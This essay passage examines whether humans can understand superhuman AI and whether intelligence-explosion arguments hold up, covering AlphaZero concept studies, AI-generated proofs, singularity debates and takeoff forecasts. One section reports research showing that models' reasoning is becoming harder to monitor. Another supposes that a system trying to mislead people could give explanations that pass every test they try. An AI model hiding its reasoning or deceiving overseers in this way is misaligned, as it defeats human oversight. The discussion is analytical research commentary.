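Chess is one of the few fields where people have tried to learn from a system far better than themselves. AlphaZero, another Google DeepMind program, learned the game in 2017 by playing 44 million games against itself, starting with only the rules. It then won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, and lost none.

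Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas inside AlphaZero that human players don't have, and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. The work went in stages:

1. They took positions where AlphaZero's search strongly preferred one line of play to another, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.
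2. They used example positions to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept only the concepts that helped it.
3. They compared the remaining concepts with human games and kept those that were more typical of AlphaZero's play.
4. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

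The four grandmasters solved between 0 and 38% of the first puzzles and between 42 and 58% of the new ones. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Nobody explained the concepts in words, so the players had to work them out from the moves. Testing them on new positions was a sensible way to measure comprehension, because memorising the earlier answers would not have helped.

The evidence is limited, though. The smallest gain was one extra puzzle out of 16, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The second stage also discarded the great majority of candidates. Many were probably useless, but the rest would have included any ideas too subtle for the weaker program to learn from examples. So the study shows that some of what a superhuman player knows can be taught, but not how much.

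Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions hardly changed for decades, then rose after programs began to beat the best players in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings. In both games the best humans still have no realistic chance against the best programs, so learning a machine's ideas doesn't give people its ability.

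### Proofs that people check before they understand them

Checking a result can be far easier than finding it. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number into two primes, which took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the factors back together in much less than a second. A system could be far better than us at finding such results, and we could still check every one.

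In July 2026, Levant Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced an AI result on the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when a transformation made of polynomials can be reversed. Others had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

A badly written proof takes longer to check. Alpöge posted one and later agreed with complaints about the write-up. Experts told Quanta Magazine that a consensus would take some time to form, though early signs suggested the proof was right. One of them, Phillip Engel, had written a note that streamlined the argument and had done enough of the computations to convince himself. In that case, a mathematician could improve on the explanation that came with the machine's result.

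The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows how far people's ability to check a proof can exceed their understanding of it. Quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones when the data contain the right kind of hidden pattern. In 2008 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that this almost never happens with random data, if speed is measured by how many times each computer has to read its input. They reduced the question to the claim that if the value of a low-degree polynomial varies enough as its inputs change, at least one input must substantially influence it.

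A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved Aaronson and Ambainis's conjecture in November 2026 with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the company then checked it with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), Lean found no gaps or added assumptions in the four final theorems, and two independent versions of Lean repeated the check. People still have to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what Aaronson and Ambainis meant. One of the theorems also relies on an earlier result that nobody had formalised.

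After 18 years of thinking about the problem, Aaronson wrote that he didn't fully understand the proof but considered it correct, as UA.News reports in *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. Other people understood it better, so his difficulty doesn't show that the proof was beyond human comprehension. The company had shown it to specialists before announcing it, and a group of leading researchers explained the result. Infobae names four people at Stanford who read the proof and had proved a special case themselves in August.

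The proof also uses familiar ideas. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* traces it to earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. The key step is a new inequality that comes from using determinants, which students learn in a first linear algebra course, to pair up strings of zeros and ones. Aaronson probably didn't find the proof himself more for lack of time than lack of ability.

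In mathematics, the main limit on understanding AI-generated proofs may be people's time. *Even more on AI and math*, written just after its author saw an AI produce a presumably correct proof of a challenging open problem, doubts that people have enough capacity to understand all the coming proofs deeply or to find more readable versions. One researcher it mentions already has a collection of AI-generated proofs that he hasn't had time to write up. The essay also notes that a proof should both establish that a statement is true and give insight into it, while the proof assistant Lean serves only the first purpose.

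Machinery is harder to check than mathematics. Matt Pines, the chief executive of Physical Superintelligence, told TechCrunch that physics differs from mathematics because experiments have to confirm computed conclusions. Tests of a new motor would also cover only the conditions that somebody thought to try. Understanding how the motor works would help people guess where else it might fail.

### Reasoning that nobody sees

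Until recently, people could follow much of what a language model was doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) argued that hard tasks make this written reasoning necessary. A model produces text one fragment at a time and does a fixed amount of layered processing for each fragment. If a problem needs a longer series of dependent steps than the layers can hold, the model has to write out intermediate results in text that people can read.

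The argument still holds for long enough problems, but the threshold has moved quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some are weakening faster than they expected.

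The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the earlier models managed problems that would take about six minutes.

Outside researchers found much the same. *Think Fast*, by Gould, Ward and colleagues, collected over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks to measure how well models reason without writing anything down. Using data up to April 2026, it forecast that the task length at which models have an even chance of success would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. Their follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, years ahead of that forecast. The test was almost too easy for Astra, which answered so many questions correctly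 that the researchers could only place the true figure between eight minutes and an hour.

The problems are still within human comprehension, since a strong student can solve them in 40 minutes. People can also still check Astra's answers, but they can no longer see the working. Astra can write out a solution afterwards, but that solution may not match what happened inside the network.

How much of a model's reasoning people can see depends partly on money. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which found the same trend toward reasoning that is harder to monitor and traced it partly to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing. Earlier OpenAI research had found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful one with a short chain. The small model is easier to oversee but needs more computing,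 which adds up for a company that handles millions of requests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). A researcher quoted in the article says AI agents now produce so much activity that people can't realistically monitor them without using more AI.

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal activity directly, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. This works best when the patterns inside the network correspond to concepts people already have. Their chess study suggests that people can also learn some concepts they lack, though each handful takes a research project.

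### A shrinking share

The claim that the system's capacity would be beyond human comprehension is defensible only in a practical sense. People could probably understand any particular machine the system built, given its help or enough time to take the machine apart, but they would understand a smaller and smaller share of all its machines.

Suppose there are 100 teams of specialists, and each needs a year to understand a new kind of machine. The system produces 100 new kinds in the first year and doubles that number every year. After ten years it has produced 102,300 kinds, and people understand 1,000 of them, or about 1%. Twice as many teams would understand about 2%. These numbers are invented, but any fixed number of teams would fall behind if the number of new designs kept doubling. Understanding a new kind of machine may also take longer than a year. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899,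 and nobody knew how it worked until the pharmacologist John Vane explained it in 1971.

The situation may be better than the 1% figure suggests. Many new designs would be small variations on old ones, and people could concentrate on the machines that could do the most harm. They could also ask the system, or another AI, to explain its designs, which would save most of the specialists' time. But someone who can't follow the details can't easily tell a simplified explanation from a false one. People could test an explanation as Schut and colleagues tested their grandmasters, by using it to predict what the machine will do in a case the explanation didn't cover. That would catch a careless explanation, but a system trying to mislead people could give them one that works in every case they are likely to try.

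## Whether an intelligence-explosion argument can rest on an unforecastable takeoff

The fewer of a system's machines people understand, the easier it is to imagine that the system could do anything. Some accounts of an intelligence explosion go further and treat the difficulty of forecasting as a reason to expect enormous growth. They seldom write the argument out, but it seems to be this:

1. A self-improving system gains control of machinery and starts to build machines of its own design.
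2. Nobody can forecast what happens next.
3. So we should expect the system to gain vast power, or at least we can't rule it out.

An unforecastable takeoff gives us no reason to expect vast power, just as an unforecastable share price gives us no reason to buy the shares. Under strong unpredictability, the system might double its machinery every week, or it might wreck its only chip plant in the first month and never recover, and nothing we know favours either outcome. Expecting vast power also means making a forecast, so nobody who thinks forecasting is impossible can consistently expect it. In 1993, Vinge described the future as hidden behind an opaque wall but also predicted ever faster progress behind it. That prediction may be right, but he based it on the idea that smarter designers work faster, not on the future being unforecastable.

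Even a very intelligent system might not try to take over everything. In the 1998 discussion, Michael Nielsen distinguished a Dominant AI, which takes control wherever people care about being in charge, from a Limited AI, which doesn't, and remarked that Richard Feynman never ran for president. People and bacteria both have good claims to be the dominant species on Earth, and a superintelligence might likewise occupy a niche that people hardly use. Omohundro's point that resources help with nearly all goals makes a modest superintelligence less likely, but that argument rests on what we know about goals rather than on our ignorance about the takeoff.

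Uncertainty about growth can raise the expected size of the outcome. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a stock of machines will double ten times in a decade, which multiplies it by 1,024. Another gives even odds to no doublings and to twenty. Both expect ten doublings on average, but the second forecaster's average stock is about 524,000 times the original, because twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. If the Earth has room for only 13 doublings, the average is still about 4,100 times the original. Someone who cares about the average size should therefore take fast growth seriously even when it is far from certain. But the second forecaster still thinks a stall is as likely as an explosion, and the calculation needs odds that nobody can state if growth is strongly unpredictable.

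### What "we can't rule it out" supports

The weaker conclusion, that a takeoff might lead to vast power, is true, but a takeoff might also stall.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that showing very fast growth is physically possible, or that our evidence leaves it open, is far too little to support belief in an intelligence explosion. He considers the claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, evidence that is ten times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't raises it to about 1%. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves it at 1 in 1,000, and our inability to forecast the takeoff is evidence of that kind.

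One could argue that the starting probability should be higher, because Hanson's history contains four earlier jumps in the growth rate and a fifth wouldn't be unprecedented. That argument also relies on evidence about growth.

Defenders can answer that a small probability is enough when so much is at stake. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes that if there is even a small chance of an intelligence explosion, people would do well to think about what forms it might take and whether they can influence it. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, argues that a 1% chance within a century justifies having at least a hundred people think hard about it now. That is a modest request, since it leaves thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment.

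But the 1% figure needs some basis, and people also have to know which precautions would help. Bostrom noted in 1998 that strong unpredictability would remove any reason to steer the outcome, because nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect the world afterwards. A homeowner who doesn't know whether the river will flood this century can still sensibly move the boiler upstairs, because she knows that water collects in the basement. If she knew nothing about floods, then for all she knew the attic might be just as dangerous. Chalmers likewise suggests giving the early systems good values because he expects them to design successors that share those values, and expects the last system's values to determine much of what happens.

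Wide uncertainty can justify precaution, but strong unpredictability can't. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that a plan is bad if it needs more time than an explosion in 2027 would leave, and also bad if it depends on the explosion coming in 2027 and has no fallback for a later one. Planning this way under wide uncertainty requires a range of dates.

Anders Sandberg made a more practical complaint in 1998, that many discussions end with the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as believers end an argument by saying it is God's will. He thought this also made people feel helpless. Hanson agreed, and said that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse that period. He asked Vinge to rebuke them in turn, since Vinge himself liked to think about what would come afterwards.

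Another way of giving up is what Nielsen called the Defeatist Hypothesis, which says that new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so predictions are pointless. Even if the first half is true, the second doesn't follow, because people don't yet know what the laws allow. Computer science adds further limits. For example, no program on an ordinary computer can efficiently work out the output of every enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Nielsen thought there was a lot of work of this kind left to do, and all of it would narrow the range of possible futures without requiring anyone to guess a design.

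### Thorstad's doubts about the growth

An argument for an intelligence explosion needs evidence that growth would be fast and would last, because it can't rest on ignorance about the takeoff. Thorstad argues that nobody has produced this evidence, not that an explosion is impossible. Some of his reasons are versions of ones Hanson gave in 1998, or apply to factories as much as to software: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow everything, and growth has physical limits.

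He has better data on the first of these. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would escape this decline, because the problems themselves are difficult, whoever works on them.

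That seems right, but it settles less than he suggests. An eighteenfold fall over 43 years means the industry had to double its research effort about once a decade to keep the same pace. Human researchers can just about manage that. The number of AI researchers depends on chips and software and could probably double much faster, in which case harder problems needn't slow progress until chips run short.

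Thorstad's most distinctive argument is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he finds hard to believe. He invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a sensible performance measure that grows exponentially, and says nobody has.

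Whether growth looks linear depends on the scale, however. In chess, a gain of 400 points in the standard rating multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Since 2025, defenders have also been able to answer Thorstad's challenge with data that Thorstad couldn't have considered. METR has found that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has grown exponentially. But this answer is disputed, because Naam reports that the length of the tasks OpenAI's systems could do inside the company with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

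He has a stronger case when he asks for evidence that fast growth would last. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the history of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. It fitted the past very well, but when that date passed about 8.3 billion people were alive, because families had begun to have fewer children and the growth rate had peaked by the end of the 1960s.

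Thorstad applies the same test to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the book, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort each further improvement takes. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is explosive. In Bostrom's worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. He supported the assumption of falling recalcitrance by supposing that capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the effort wasn't constant, as the semiconductor figures show. This is a good reason to reject his support for the assumption, though it doesn't show that recalcitrance would stay high once AI systems were doing the work.

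### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers states the kind of premise that a defender needs in place of unforecastability. His argument goes like this:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He adds "absent defeaters" to each step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to use it.

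Step 3 depends mainly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers mentions this case and thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this sort.

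His version needs the thesis to hold only for long enough to reach superintelligence, and only for one type of system. It also works without a single quantity called intelligence. It is enough that some ability, such as programming, makes a system better at building systems with more of that ability, and that the abilities we care about rise along with it. This last condition matters for machinery because a system might become much better at programming but only slightly better at keeping a chip plant running, and the explosion would then be limited to software.

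As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers says that a fairly small difference in design ability, like the one between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. Thorstad has two good objections. The example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it isn't evidence about later generations. It also conflates design ability with intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

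In his 2012 reply, Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument for the thesis, which he calls the key issue, and says he is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it. He also repeats a parody that a teacher offered during a discussion at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'".

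The parody has the same form as Good's argument, and hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion, so the form alone can't make Good's conclusion plausible. Chalmers suggests that teaching runs into the limits of the pupils' brains, whereas a designer of AI can change the brain. This is a real difference, but recognizing it requires some knowledge of AI.

Chalmers has a fallback in case intelligence soon stops rising. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant people on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us even if none of its thoughts were deeper than theirs. Speed and numbers might therefore have much of the effect that Good expected from greater intelligence.

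### Turning the premise into a number

Economists have since put the proportionality thesis in a form that people could try to measure. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) produces a self-sustaining software explosion if and only if r* is greater than 1, where r* measures how much AI progress adds to research relative to how much harder the next improvement has become. Each additional percent of accumulated research changes the growth rate by r* − 1 percent. If r* is 1.2, 10% more research makes progress about 2% faster, so the next 10% comes sooner, whereas if r* is 0.8, progress becomes about 2% slower and the acceleration dies out. Thorstad and Chalmers could restate much of their disagreement as one about whether r* exceeds 1 and for how long.

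The answer depends partly on whether extra thinking can stand in for extra computing power, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines. If it can, a growing population of AI researchers can keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips by choosing better experiments. If it can't, because people or AI systems eventually have to test their ideas in large experiments, the extra researchers will mostly be waiting for the same machines.

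Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth to infinite ability in finite time is harder to get than the usual equation suggests. That equation is A′ = kAʳ, where A is the system's ability and A′ is the speed at which it improves. When r is above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. But this result depends on the choice of equation. If A′ is proportional to A log(A) instead, A eventually outgrows every exponential curve without ever reaching infinity.

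Ord also points to the generation time, which is how long one system takes to produce its successor. Halving delays of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on add up to only 24 months because they shrink towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, the total improvement can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvement per generation. He expects a period of accelerating growth to end when the generation time can't fall any further. A loop that includes building machines would reach that point much earlier than one made only of software, because construction takes longer than running a program.

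Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes the infinity is real. As with the learning curves, the infinity is a sign that the model has left something out.

### A billion experts

The defenders' best reply to the charge of ignorance is that they don't need to know what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) concedes that predicting one might be like a beginner trying to predict a grandmaster's moves. But suppose there were a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. If someone showed that these AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could do it too. Understanding human experts is therefore enough to set a lower limit on what superintelligence could do. Economists already argue like this when they ask how fast output would grow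 if AI merely matched people, and get answers above 30% a year. Ord similarly argues that models in which AI only gets cheaper to run give something like a lower limit, since a real system could also make itself smarter.

This is a good argument, but anyone who uses it has dropped step 2. A lower limit is a forecast.

The comparison works only if the smarter AIs are as numerous and as fast as the experts and have the same equipment. Epoch AI suggests, as one possible assumption, that an AI worker might need the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. A billion of those would draw about 700 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of the world's average electricity use, not counting cooling. If each copy of a superintelligence needed a thousand of these chips, the same hardware would run only a million copies. A million geniuses might not be able to do everything a billion experts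 can, particularly when the work consists of many separate experiments.

Somebody also has to show that the billion experts would succeed, and nobody has done that for nanotechnology. If they would fail, we could conclude nothing from that about smarter systems. Epoch AI thinks even that result would be useful, because people could argue about which particular abilities would change the outcome.

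We also can't infer from a lower limit on ability how much faster a smarter system would be. If the experts would need four years, a superintelligence might need four years or four weeks, and the difference matters greatly to anyone preparing for the event. Besides, a system may not do everything it could, because it may have other goals or governments may stop it. Chalmers thinks the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen is that people or the systems themselves lack the motivation.

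### Exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering establishes such a lower limit by working out from known physics what a machine nobody can yet build could do. Drexler's calculations for his nanofactories are an example. Epoch AI thinks this half of the debate about AI is neglected, because people have thought hard about how capable the systems will become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. It cites Cotra's prediction that a year or two of research by a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably produce molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI finds rapid improvement of AI itself quite plausible, but is less sure that a shortage of very good workers is the main thing holding such inventions back.

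In July 2026 it proposed a procedure for finding out:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

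An invented example shows what the second step contributes. Suppose a machine needs 60 rounds of experiment, each lasting two weeks, and human engineers need four weeks after each round to work out what to try next. The project takes 360 weeks. AI engineers who think a hundred times faster cut the four weeks to a few hours, so the project takes 122 weeks, about a third as long. If the AIs are also clever enough to need only 20 rounds, it takes 41 weeks. An opponent can now dispute the number of rounds, which is much more productive than arguing about whether superintelligence is knowable.

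Epoch AI found only one public study of this kind, by Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in weeks. The economy in his input-output tables takes 14 months to double, presumably in large part because it has to copy everything that people use today.

Exploratory engineering has had some striking successes. In 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His equation says that a rocket's final speed is

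v = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Hydrogen burning with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4, so, ignoring air resistance and other losses, each tonne that escapes needs about 12 tonnes of fuel. Gunpowder manages about 1 kilometre per second and would need some 73,000 tonnes. The calculation told Tsiolkovsky which kind of fuel could work without telling him how to build the pumps or the nozzle. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. It burned alcohol instead of hydrogen, so he was right about what rockets could do and would have been wrong about that design.

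The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described geostationary communications satellites about 19 years before the first one was launched. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot, and three of them can relay signals to almost the whole world. Clarke imagined crewed space stations, because someone would have to replace the radio valves when they burned out. Transistors made the crew unnecessary, but the satellites use the orbit he described.

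Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. It still finds what is known about futurists' general accuracy fairly encouraging. A more specific problem is that Tsiolkovsky and Clarke were right about what was possible, but the third step of the procedure requires estimating how long something will take. Epoch AI says that exploratory engineering is better at showing a plausible path than at giving a date. Drexler knew his proposed machines better than anyone, but the date he suggested for nanotechnology, 2015, was too early.

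The most ambitious example in the essay is a study of replicating probes by Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg. According to Epoch AI, they worked through the physics of a 1980s probe design and a procedure for taking planets apart, and concluded that humanity could within decades launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. This goes well beyond the spherical wave of colonisation that Bostrom predicted in 1998, because it gives a path from existing knowledge to the first launch. But nobody has built a self-copying probe or taken a planet apart, so the timing depends on a series of machines that have never run. The study is most convincing as evidence that physics permits the outcome. It makes no special assumptions about AI, and Epoch AI wants people to add them.

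### Published forecasts of the takeoff

People publish forecasts of the software part of the takeoff every few months. The best known come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group starts from trends instead of physics.

Their November forecast, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reacts to METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow things down. They define this as AI so good that a company would sooner depend on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat the top human experts at virtually all tasks. They reach their dates for the superhuman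 researcher in several ways:

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much research work Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

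The spread is only about a year and a half, but the methods aren't independent, since two of them rely on METR's estimate and the other two on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic of intelligence explosions says that METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who finds it alarming, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates dramatically.

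The group's dates have moved a lot. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". They had stopped relying only on the length of tasks that AI can do, because it was unclear what length, if any, would amount to full automation. Their favourite new method estimated how quickly the speed-up that AI gives to programmers was growing. Less than three months later, they brought their dates forward sharply.

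Such forecasts have some value, but they are much less reliable than the precise dates in the table suggest, and they include little about machinery. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would still have to get its robots and laboratories, and exploratory engineering could help with that half of the forecast.

But the group published forecasts that could prove wrong. In August, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. If METR's estimate is right, a rival who had said 20% gave the outcome more than five times the probability that model did, and readers have reason to trust the rival a little more next time. Lifland and colleagues use part of their update to discuss what might have gone wrong, whereas someone who had said in August that nothing could be known would have had no forecast to correct.
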